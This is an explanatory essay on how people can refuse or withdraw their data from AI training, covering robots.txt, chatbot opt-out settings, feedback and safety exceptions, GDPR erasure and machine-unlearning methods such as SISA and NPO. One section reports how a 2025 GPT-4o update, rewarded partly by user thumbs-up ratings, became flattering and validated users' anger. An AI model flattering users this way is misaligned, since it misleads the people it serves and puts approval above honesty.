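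CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions drawn from Common Crawl. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that its makers recorded where each image file was stored but ignored the page where it appeared. They therefore missed a photographer's refusal on her own page if the file was stored on another company's server. In a sample of English-language entries, 60% of the images from the 50 largest sources came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million English entries in the full collection carry a copyright notice or claim.

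In theory, a registry could attach the refusal to the work itself. Developers would compare their data with fingerprints of the refused works and remove any matches. Exact copies would be easy to find, but translations, long quotations and close paraphrases would be much harder.

Organisations can also use contracts to pass on a refusal. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, changed its agreement with them in 2022 to let it reserve their rights. Its 2023 terms required companies that license music for online use to post a reservation too, according to the judgment in its lawsuit against OpenAI, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database. This covers licensed copies but not pirated ones. Writers of blogs and forum posts generally have no such organisation. Even in music, it may be unclear whose refusal counts, since one track can have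 several singers, a songwriter and a producer.

People who post on a platform have less control over crawlers than people with their own blog. A patient who describes an illness on a forum can't edit the forum's robots.txt, and the forum's owner can change it for money. Liu, Luo and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed their restrictions on OpenAI's GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Stack Exchange, whose users write its questions and answers. Unless a platform offers its own setting, users can only lobby it, delete their posts before the next crawl, or write elsewhere. Someone whose illness is described in another person's post has no copyright in it to reserve.

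### Opt-in and the cost of refusals

Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, conclude that opt-out puts the burden on the wrong party. Copyright normally requires the user of a work to ask permission first. Under opt-out, authors have to find every copy of their work and keep up with every new AI system, and refusing after training has no effect. Hutiri and colleagues would assume refusal unless the rightholder agrees, and they want that agreement to be more specific than a single yes or no. When someone asks a music model for a song in a certain artist's style, the system would check whether that artist permits that use. This could work for a famous singer, but it offers little to the nurse, because her views on honesty blend with those of thousands of others and influence answers that never mention her.

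Critics of opt-in usually reply that it would cost too much. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper with funding from Meta, points out that developers would need a licence for every piece of content. Biga sees the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise and notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, an article on a technology industry site, objects even to mandatory opt-out mechanisms, arguing that they would be expensive and ineffective.

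The European Copyright Society, a more disinterested group of legal scholars, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in the Like Company case that a rash decision could push Europe toward a licensing economy. Foreign multinationals might then supply AI as a service without resolving how creators consent or get paid. Large publishers would presumably get most of the licensing offers, and bloggers would get very few.

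In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much quality a model loses when its developer honours opt-outs. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The two versions were about equally good at general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers made the models worse in specialised areas such as biomedicine.

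Apertus is the best-known attempt to follow this rule at a larger scale. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of openly available data and applied robots.txt refusals retroactively, so that a site's objection also removed its pages from older crawls. This fixes one of the worst defects of robots.txt, at least for refusals made before training. The developers reported results close to the best among models with fully open data and methods. Apertus was weaker than the strongest commercial models, but those had far more money behind them, so the gap is weak evidence of how much honouring refusals reduces performance.

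Both projects tested opt-out, and their results can't be carried over to opt-in, which also loses every site that doesn't reply. If Czech site owners agreed as rarely as they refuse, the loss would rise from under 4% of sites to over 90%. Even under opt-out, the share of text lost can be much larger than the share of sites. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit of three training collections that found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains supplying the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. The case for opt-in is strongest on platforms that could ask each user at sign-up, and weakest for abandoned pages whose owners nobody can trace.

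### Applying the five tests

Most people don't know enough to make an informed refusal. Even among artists, who are worried about AI training, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, and the proportion among forum users is probably higher. Delegated consent protects people who know nothing about it, but they still haven't made an informed refusal.

Opting out is easier for people who own the site where their work appears. The nurse only has to add a few lines to a file, though she may lose visibility in Gemini's answers. The forum patient would have to leave the forum or delete the post, which is a serious loss if other patients are the reason for being there.

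The main training crawlers of the large American companies probably obey a refusal on the nurse's own site, while some others probably don't. She can't check what a developer did with her text, however. Szpunar refers rightholders to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires, but a blogger can't look up her own pages in a summary.

Refusing early has a great advantage when judged by its effect on the model. If no copy of an essay enters the training set, the model by definition has never learned from it, and nobody needs to estimate what removal would have achieved. One old crawl or pasted copy of the essay is enough to lose that certainty.

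None of the six tools stops a model from predicting what a person has withheld. A model can learn how nurses talk to dying patients from other nurses' blogs, and a colleague's post may mention the diagnosis that the nurse left out of her own. A robots.txt file on her blog is no substitute for leaving out a fact that must stay private.

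## Keeping conversations and ratings out of training

When the hospice nurse asks a chatbot how to tell a patient that treatment has stopped working, her words go directly to a company that may train on them, without a crawler collecting them. That company can carry out her refusal without the cooperation of other websites, if she finds the right setting and it covers what she thinks it covers.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on consumer chats by default, counting Anthropic, which changed its terms later that year. Amazon's written policies didn't cover this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, in which Amazon reserves the right to use conversations to improve its AI models. Four of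 the six also appeared to train on children's chats. Such rules take time to find, since OpenAI alone spread them over at least six documents.

Business customers usually get the opposite default. If the nurse's hospital pays for a business account, the questions she asks through it stay out of training unless the hospital agrees to share them, while the same questions typed into her own account are used for training unless she objects.

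### What the switches cover

In late 2026, users still usually have to act to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI trains on chats from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone", according to *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google uses one setting, "Keep activity", to control both training and whether Gemini saves past conversations, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft gives Copilot users one switch for conversations in general and another for voice. Of these four companies, only Anthropic promises to keep older chats, as well as new ones, out of future training, in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Meta offers people in the EU an objection form, which it announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

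| Chatbot | How to refuse | Effect on earlier chats | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | None promised | Saved chats stay in the history; temporary chats last up to 30 days |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Settings, Privacy, "Help improve our AI models" | Future training runs leave them out | Up to 5 years if the user allows training |
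| Gemini (Google) | Gemini Apps activity, "Keep activity" | None; the user must delete them | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Privacy, "Training on conversation activity" and "Training on voice conversations" | None promised | 18 months |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Objection form in the EU | Deleted chats stay out of future training, by Meta's account in 2024 | As long as Meta says it needs them |

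Suppose the nurse talks to a chatbot in January, opts out in June, and the company starts a new training run in July. Anthropic would leave her January chats out of the July run, but they would remain in any run already under way in June and in every finished model. OpenAI's promise in *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers only new conversations, not her January chats.

With Gemini, she would have to delete the January chats herself, and Google might still have copies. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers read them, which hides the user's identity from the reviewers. It keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, and says that deleting a chat doesn't delete the reviewed copy because that copy is no longer connected to the account.

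Microsoft has narrowed its promise to users who opt out of training. Opting out used to exclude a user's "past, present, and future" data, according to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), but Microsoft now mentions only future conversations. The new wording gives users less to hold the company to, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft trains on anything it previously left out.

ChatGPT's voice mode and OpenAI's coding tool Codex have separate training settings, and a choice made while signed out applies only in that browser. Even with the main setting off, OpenAI may train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which are for more sensitive work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Google's setting doesn't stop the company from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

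Meta offered no opt-out outside Brazil and Europe in November 2024, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). A year later, PolitiFact looked into a post on X that recommended a form for opting out. The form only lets people report that Meta's AI has included someone's personal information in an answer.

### Exceptions for feedback and safety

Rating an answer can make a conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. If she presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Under the terms in *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may store the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it after detaching it from her user ID. When she rates a Gemini answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Microsoft mentions no such exception in its description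 of Copilot's training controls.

Suppose the nurse spends an evening discussing her diagnosis, then opens a new chat to draft a letter and gives a reply a thumbs-down for a clumsy sentence. In ChatGPT or Claude, that rating makes only the chat about the letter available for training, while in Gemini it can also make the chat about her diagnosis available.

Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reports that Anthropic was already warning users in a dialog box when they gave feedback. A warning at that moment makes the click a fair sign of consent. OpenAI is less consistent. Its help centre mentions the exception, but the page of the same title on its main site, updated in March 2026, describes the opt-out without mentioning it.

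Safety review is the other common exception. Even if a user has opted out, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. Anthropic keeps these conversations for up to two years and the scores from its automated safety systems for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Google's reviewers may also read chats for safety when Keep activity is off.

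If the nurse's question about a fatal dose of morphine triggers a flag, her conversation may affect which questions from other nurses trigger one. She would then have influenced what people can ask Claude, even if Claude never trained on her words.

This exception makes sense because people who plan to misuse a chatbot have the most to gain from opting out, and a safety system trained only on the remaining chats would have few examples of the misuse it needs to catch. That justifies using a flagged chat to detect misuse, but not to make Claude more pleasant. Anthropic's stated purposes mostly stay within that limit, although one of them, to "advance our safety research", could cover a great deal.

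### How ratings made GPT-4o flattering

The feedback exception allows training on the data that can most directly shape a model's values. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives learning from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of how its models can use consumer data.

This went badly for OpenAI in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more flattering and led it to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

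In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training rewards each answer by this formula:

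total reward = main score + w × user-feedback score

An honest answer has a main score of 2.0 and a feedback score of 0.2, while a flattering answer has scores of 1.5 and 1.2. If the feedback score has a weight w of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 2.06 to 1.86. If OpenAI raises w to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 2.22 to 2.12, even though no rater or user has changed their mind.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

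Users rated single answers without choosing a flattering model overall, and OpenAI decided how much the ratings should count. A user who dislikes flattery and never rates answers leaves the feedback to people who enjoy it, but giving a thumbs-down sends OpenAI her conversation. In ChatGPT or Claude, she can reveal less by asking a similar question in a new chat, without personal details, and rating the answer there. In Gemini, this works only if she has discussed nothing private in the previous 24 hours.

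### Anthropic's change of default

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that before September 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude users' chats only if they had explicitly enabled it. On 28 August 2025, the company announced that it would train on chats unless users opted out. Existing users received a pop-up with a toggle labelled "You can help improve Claude", which they had to uncheck to refuse, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025).

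MacRumors gave 28 September as the deadline for choosing whether to allow training, but Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives 8 October, so the company seems to have extended it. After that date, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Allowing training also extended data storage from 30 days to five years. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so a user who resumed an old conversation about an illness could bring it under them.

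The pop-up met most of Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent. It showed users that they had a choice, set a deadline, and made refusing as easy as moving a toggle. Those who refused could keep using Claude. But because the toggle was already on, someone who clicked through to get back to work gave the same answer as someone who had thought about it and agreed. Anthropic can't tell the two apart, but it could have if the toggle had been off by default.

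A pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent under the GDPR, but Wheeler notes that Anthropic cited a different legal ground, its "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. With this change, Anthropic asked users more fairly than most companies do, but it chose a poor way to find out what they wanted. People tend to keep default settings, as a company that wants both data and consent should know.

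### What users know and do

Few people seem to use training opt-outs, even when their conversations are intimate. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao et al., 2026) surveyed 354 American adults who turn to chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Of those shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one in such conversations, while 46% of those shown the option to delete a conversation had used it. Each person saw only four of nine privacy controls, so the 14% is about 22 of roughly 157 people, and the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower.

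Not all of the other 86% agreed to training. Some participants didn't understand what it involved, and one couldn't tell whether their words would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. Of the nine controls, the training opt-out did least to make people feel protected, partly because it alerted them to a use of their conversations they hadn't considered. Another 24 participants understood the control but objected to giving a company valuable data for free.

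OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", correctly indicates that a user's data will train a shared chatbot. King and colleagues criticise it as an attempt to make users feel guilty about refusing, and that seems right too. The label also presents improvement as certain, which GPT-4o's users would have had reason to dispute.

Deletion may protect more people than the opt-out does, without their knowing it. Anthropic doesn't use deleted chats to train future models, so someone who deletes a conversation to hide it from a partner also withholds it from later versions of Claude. Deleting a Gemini chat offers less protection if a reviewer has already read it.

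People care about being asked before their chatbot conversations are shared. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, although 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Each participant then judged 30 invented cases of data sharing. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable. The type of recipient, such as a hospital or a technology company, had no detectable effect, and neither did the purpose, which in some cases was training future models. Participants may have disliked all of the recipients and purposes, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to them.

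### Paid raters

Paid raters at least know that somebody will use their judgments. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists crowd workers among the sources of its training data. At Google, trained reviewers assess whether Gemini's answers are inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which help the models improve. A reviewed chat can therefore contribute both the user's views and the reviewer's.

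Informed consent, however, requires more than knowing that a company will use a rating. A rater who chooses the gentler answer about chemotherapy would also need to know which company is buying her rating, that it may set a standard for how AI answers strangers, and whether she can withdraw it.

A paid rater can stop at any time, but withdrawing past ratings is much harder. The consumer settings cover a user's own chats, not ratings that a company has bought. Anthropic lets people request the deletion of their personal data or object to its use, but warns that these rights are limited and that requests involving training data are complex. Once a developer has permanently separated a rating from the worker's identity, it may no longer count as personal data. Much like a patient who leaves a drug trial, the rater can then quit but cannot insist on erasure. This is fairer to her than to an unpaid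 user because she was paid, provided that she knew what she was selling.

Some contributors are unhappy with the arrangement. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and identified what they call the "reluctant data contributor". They argue that people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have agency (the capacity to shape what comes of their contribution). In their account, contributors often become involved without consent, and accepting broad terms of service doesn't count as consent. One participant, called Katie in the paper, became an activist after a frustrating period as a data worker, an example of what Hirschman would call voice following exit.

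The researchers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so they probably missed many contented raters, and 12 interviews can't show how common reluctance is. Their procedure shows that better consent is possible on a small scale. They told participants about the study in writing, paid them $25, and let them remove information after the interview. A company could similarly give raters a few weeks to withdraw their judgments before training begins, while it can still find them.

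### Whether refusing works

The evidence on whether people understand what they are refusing is poor. Claude's pop-up showed the choice to every existing user, but a person can find the main switch in any of these products without learning about the feedback exception.

Users lose little by refusing training in ChatGPT, where they keep their chat history, or in Copilot, where they can keep personalised answers. They lose more in Gemini. With Keep activity off, Google saves no lasting history, disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace and disables tasks that need a remote browser. A nurse who relies on Gemini to sort her email therefore has to choose between that help and refusing training. Some of these features may need stored data, but a company can store chats without training on them, as OpenAI does by keeping the two settings separate.

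Where a service has no opt-out, the only way to refuse completely is to stop using it. According to PolitiFact, Meta's users can't deactivate its AI in Facebook, Instagram or Threads, though they can avoid talking to it. For some people in Kwesi and colleagues' survey, giving up a chatbot would mean losing emotional support, and a rater who refuses loses pay. Both are in a similar position to Hume's poor peasant, who has no free choice to leave his country.

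Users also have to trust the companies to honor their choices. In a survey by Kwesi and colleagues, nearly one in six participants had stopped believing that any control could protect them. That seems too pessimistic, because breaking a written promise carries legal risk. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete misused personal data and the algorithms trained on it, though none of those companies was a large developer of language models.

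As with essays, it is better to refuse early, because a chat that never enters training has no effect on the model, and a late refusal doesn't change a model that is already finished. The nurse's refusal, early or late, doesn't protect her from what other people share. If a friend passes her private messages to Meta's AI, Meta may train on them, and a public photo caption that mentions her can enter the training data even if she has never had a Meta account.

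## Removing a person's data from a trained model

Suppose the hospice nurse finds out that a company has already trained its chatbot on her essays, chats and ratings. She can ask the company to delete them, but it can't remove them from the chatbot's weights the way it would delete a file, because the weights are billions of numbers that her data and everyone else's helped to set.

### What the law lets her demand

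The GDPR gives her three rights. If the company relied on her consent, she can withdraw it. If it relied on a legitimate interest, as Anthropic does, she can object for reasons specific to her situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override hers. She can also demand erasure under Article 17, for example after withdrawing consent or because the company used her data unlawfully. But withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful. If the company trained lawfully, whether it has to change the finished model depends on whether her personal data are still in it.

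Ireland's privacy regulator put a version of that question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data even if nobody designed the model to reveal any. It considers a model anonymous only if the chances of extracting a person's training data directly from the model and of obtaining such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data, so they may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach.

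Under this test, the nurse has a claim if the chatbot can produce her diagnosis. She probably has none if her essays made the chatbot slightly more likely to tell dying patients the truth, because nobody could learn anything about her from that change. The board didn't discuss values, but its test protects facts about people far better than their wish not to influence a model.

The EDPB says that if a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. They may also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. But if the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and the unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful, so the company could pay a fine for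 the training and keep the model.

The board also lists measures that help a company show that its interests outweigh those of the people whose data it uses. The company can wait between collecting data and training on it, which gives people time to object and may be the most useful measure for someone like the nurse. It can also offer an unconditional opt-out, erase data on request even where Article 17 doesn't require it, and let people report text that the model has memorised.

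Enforcement has been uneven. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court later overturned the decision (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*).

The law may also change. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on a package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already do this, on disputed legal grounds. The member states would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so the board's test for models would presumably still apply.

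None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its position before February 2027. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the EU's data protection supervisor raised "key concerns" about the wider package in February 2026, according to the EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page. The privacy campaign group noyb, in its article *AI*, says the member states have approved "digital expropriation". If the change passes, fewer people will have given consent that they can withdraw, and the right to object will matter more.

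American regulators have gone as far as ordering companies to delete models and algorithms built with personal data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading users about the feature. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

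Destroying a model ends everyone's influence on it, but orders to do so are penalties for a company's misconduct, and a user can't demand one as a right. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) says that erasing a whole model because one person asks is probably "an extreme, over-broad interpretation" of the GDPR. A regulator who has to act proportionately would very likely agree.

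### Deleted from what?

When a company tells the nurse it has deleted her essays, it may mean that it erased them from its stored dataset, will leave them out of the next model, or has removed their effect from the model people are using now. Erasing them from the dataset doesn't change the current model. It also doesn't keep them out of the next one if a crawler collects them again, so the company needs a lasting record of her refusal.

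Leaving her essays out of the next model's training data works better, and is the most that the chatbot companies promise in their settings. But the essays can still influence that model if the company trains it on text from the current one, the way the student models picked up their teachers' leanings.

A chatbot also uses data stored outside its model. Xu and colleagues point out that information can survive in search indexes, caches and an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. If the chatbot looks up the nurse's blog while answering, it can quote her essays even if its model was never trained on them.

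### Retraining from scratch

The surest way to change the current model is to replace it with one trained without the nurse's data. The developer finds and removes every copy of her data, then repeats the whole training with the same recipe. Training involves chance, so the same data and recipe can produce different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires each possible model to be as likely as it would have been if her data had never been included, rather than requiring one particular result. Xu and colleagues stress that giving the same answers to a limited set of questions doesn't meet this standard.

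Researchers often call retraining without the person's data the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, and thousands of people may ask for their data to be removed. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could collect requests and handle many in one training run. Companies that replace their models regularly could then honour old requests at little extra cost, as long as they pretrain each new model from scratch. If they instead continue training the old weights and release the result under a new version number, the removed data will still affect the model.

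### Sharded training

Sharded training reduces the computation needed to delete data later. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2021 and named it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer splits the dataset into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. The system answers a question by taking a vote among the 20 models or averaging their predictions.

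If the nurse's essay is in shard 7, only model 7 was trained on it. The developer deletes the essay and retrains only that model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all 20. Slicing reduces the computation further: the developer trains model 7 on its shard in stages and saves a copy before each one, so retraining can start from the copy saved before the stage that includes the essay.

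The saving shrinks as more people leave. If each deletion falls on a random shard, a given shard escapes it with a probability of 95%. After k deletions, the developer can expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95^k) shards:

| Random deletions | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

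These figures apply only if the developer handles the requests together. If it retrains a shard after each request, 20 deletions take as much computation as training everything again.

Removing one person's data can also require many separate deletions. If the developer assigned the nurse's 500 essays to shards at random, removing them would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. Keeping each person's data in one shard solves this for chats, which are tied to an account, but not for essays that colleagues have copied onto other sites.

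Sharding has a drawback even if nobody asks to have their data removed. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the ability of large language models depends heavily on how much text they learn from. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, exact unlearning generally depends on dividing the dataset. The strongest guarantee short of full retraining therefore generally requires a design that the makers of large chatbots have good reason to avoid.

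### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust its weights for a short time. The developer assembles a forget set, here the nurse's essays, and usually a retain set of other text that represents what the model should keep. Xu and colleagues give the usual objective as a sum, which training tries to lower:

total loss = λ_f × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss + γ × distance from the old weights

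The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at predicting the nurse's essays, and the retain loss falls as it gets better at predicting everything else. The optional last term discourages large changes to the weights. The numbers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts.

The simplest forget loss runs ordinary training in reverse, a method called gradient ascent. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Training normally raises this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

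L_GA = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

The loss is −0.69 when the model gives a sentence a probability of 0.5, −3.0 at 0.05, and −5.3 at 0.005. The loss has no lower limit, so the method keeps reducing it even after the model has effectively forgotten the sentence, and each update changes weights that the model needs for other things. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". In their tests, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish.

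Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from preference training. Direct preference optimisation learns from a preferred and a rejected answer. NPO treats each text in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred one beside it, and minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^β)

Here π_old is the model before unlearning and π is the model during it. The ratio π/π_old starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. Because of the 1 inside the logarithm, the loss can't go below zero, and it levels off as the ratio approaches zero. β controls how soon the updates shrink, and the factor 2/β makes the first step the same size as in gradient ascent.

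For each text, NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but it multiplies the push by

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_old^β)

At the start, W is 1. With β = 1, W drops to 0.18 when the text has become ten times less likely and to 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.89 when the text is ten times less likely, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

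They also tested NPO on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using TOFU, a dataset of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained the model on all the authors, made it forget some of them, and compared it with a model trained only on the others. They counted the forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models' answers (p > 0.05).

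In the test that removed 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. Gradient ascent did best at the easiest task, forgetting 1%, but its performance there peaked after six steps and then got much worse. The right time to stop varied, which makes gradient ascent hard to use in practice.

The retain loss also helped with forgetting, up to a point. As its weight rose from 0 to 2, the model resembled the retrained one more closely, but at a weight of 5 the resemblance declined. Zhang and colleagues think the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it.

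These results are encouraging but come from a favourable case. A model passes when the test detects no difference, and a different test might detect one. The model had also learned about the authors in one short round of training, and the researchers had the exact text they wanted it to forget. The nurse's essays would be scattered through an enormous pretraining set, along with quotations and paraphrases that an easily assembled forget set would miss. NPO also doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten. Bogen and colleagues note that other approximate methods come with mathematical proofs, but that nearly all of these were for simpler models that sort things into categories.

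Another drawback for real people is that the model may make up facts about them. When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, a model trained with the best version of NPO wrote fluent sentences with the wrong facts. This counts as success because a model that had never heard of the author might answer the same way, but the nurse might prefer a chatbot that declines to discuss her health to one that makes up a diagnosis.

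### Keeping contributions separable

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the contributions separate. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this with a mixture of experts, a model made of several modules and a router that selects among them.

All the data owners start from the same public model. A medical publisher, for instance, adds an expert module and trains it on its own articles while the public model stays frozen, so the module learns to work with a model that won't change. The publisher gives the developer the finished module but keeps the articles. The developer then combines the modules from all the owners into one model without training them together. If the publisher later leaves, the developer removes the publisher's module, and the remaining weights were never trained on its articles.

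This is exact removal without retraining, and it seems the most promising design for organisations that want to contribute for a limited time. It is less useful to individuals. The nurse's 500 essays are far too little text to train a module, so she would have to share one with other writers, and the developer would have to retrain the shared module when she left.

The modules also have to stay separable through later training. If a company combines them and then runs RLHF on the whole model, the answers that get rewarded depend partly on the publisher's module. Some of what that module contributed can then pass into the shared weights, where removing the module no longer removes it. To let someone withdraw their influence on the model's values this way, a company would have to keep the effects of RLHF separable too.

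### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two aims. Removal means that certain training data no longer affect the model's weights. Suppression means that certain content no longer appears in the model's answers. A developer can achieve either without the other.

In their example, a company could retrain an image model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, and the model might still draw him by combining what it has learned from other pictures. Similarly, a chatbot that was not trained on the nurse's essays could write one much like them. Conversely, a filter could block every answer that contains her name while the weights still hold everything the model learned from her essays. Filters are also imperfect, because no one can anticipate everything that people will ask or how they will use the answers.

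Whether the nurse needs suppression or removal depends on what she wants to withhold. To hide her diagnosis, she mainly needs suppression, because the model may have learned it from a colleague's post that she has no right to delete. But to block the diagnosis with a filter, the company must keep some record of her and the diagnosis. If she objects to the use of her essays, only removal would address her objection, because a chatbot that no longer quotes them is still a product the company built with her work.

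Neither aim fits the nurse's wish to withhold influence very well. Removal works on particular items in a dataset, but Bogen and colleagues point out that it can't target a pattern the model has learned across many of them, such as a general idea of how to make a toxic molecule. A preference for honesty with dying patients is such a pattern. Retraining without the nurse's data removes her small contribution to it but leaves those of thousands of other people. Suppressing the preference would mean training the chatbot to be less honest, which she presumably doesn't want and has no right to impose on the others.

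This seriously limits what unlearning can do, but it doesn't mean her right to leave has failed. If the model would have the same values without her, a company that removes her share has done everything one person can reasonably ask. The argument is a reason not to present unlearning as a way for people to take back a model's values. A developer can change those values with further training, as the experiments with balanced survey answers showed, but that is a decision about how the model should behave, and it doesn't withdraw anyone's data.

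### Removing a rater's comparisons

Ratings enter the model late in training, so in principle a company can remove them with less computation than it would need to remove essays. It deletes the rater's comparisons and retrains the reward model without them. It then repeats reinforcement learning with the new reward model, starting from the copy of the language model it saved before that stage. It doesn't have to repeat pretraining, which takes the most computation.

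If the company only refits the reward model, the chatbot doesn't change. It was trained on the old reward model's scores, and it keeps the habits they rewarded. The company would also have to redo anything it built on the old chatbot, such as examples the chatbot wrote for later training.

Using gradient ascent as a shortcut can reverse a person's influence on the model instead of removing it. Suppose the nurse was one of the 70 raters out of 100 who chose answer A in the chemotherapy example. Without her, 69 of 99 chose it, so the gap between the scores should shrink from 0.85 to 0.83, and the predicted preference from 70% to 69.7%. Gradient ascent on her comparison shrinks the gap, but it doesn't automatically stop at 0.83. The updates grow stronger as the gap closes, and if they continue long enough, the reward model will favour the other answer.

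There seems to be little research on removing one rater's influence from a language model. The closest work is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) (not the team that studied survey answers). Their method starts from a bad answer and looks for the comparisons that best explain its high score. It then uses gradient ascent to reduce the effect of those comparisons on the reward model. Finally, it fine-tunes the language model to score well with the new reward model on the prompts it answered badly, while keeping its behaviour on other prompts close to what it was.

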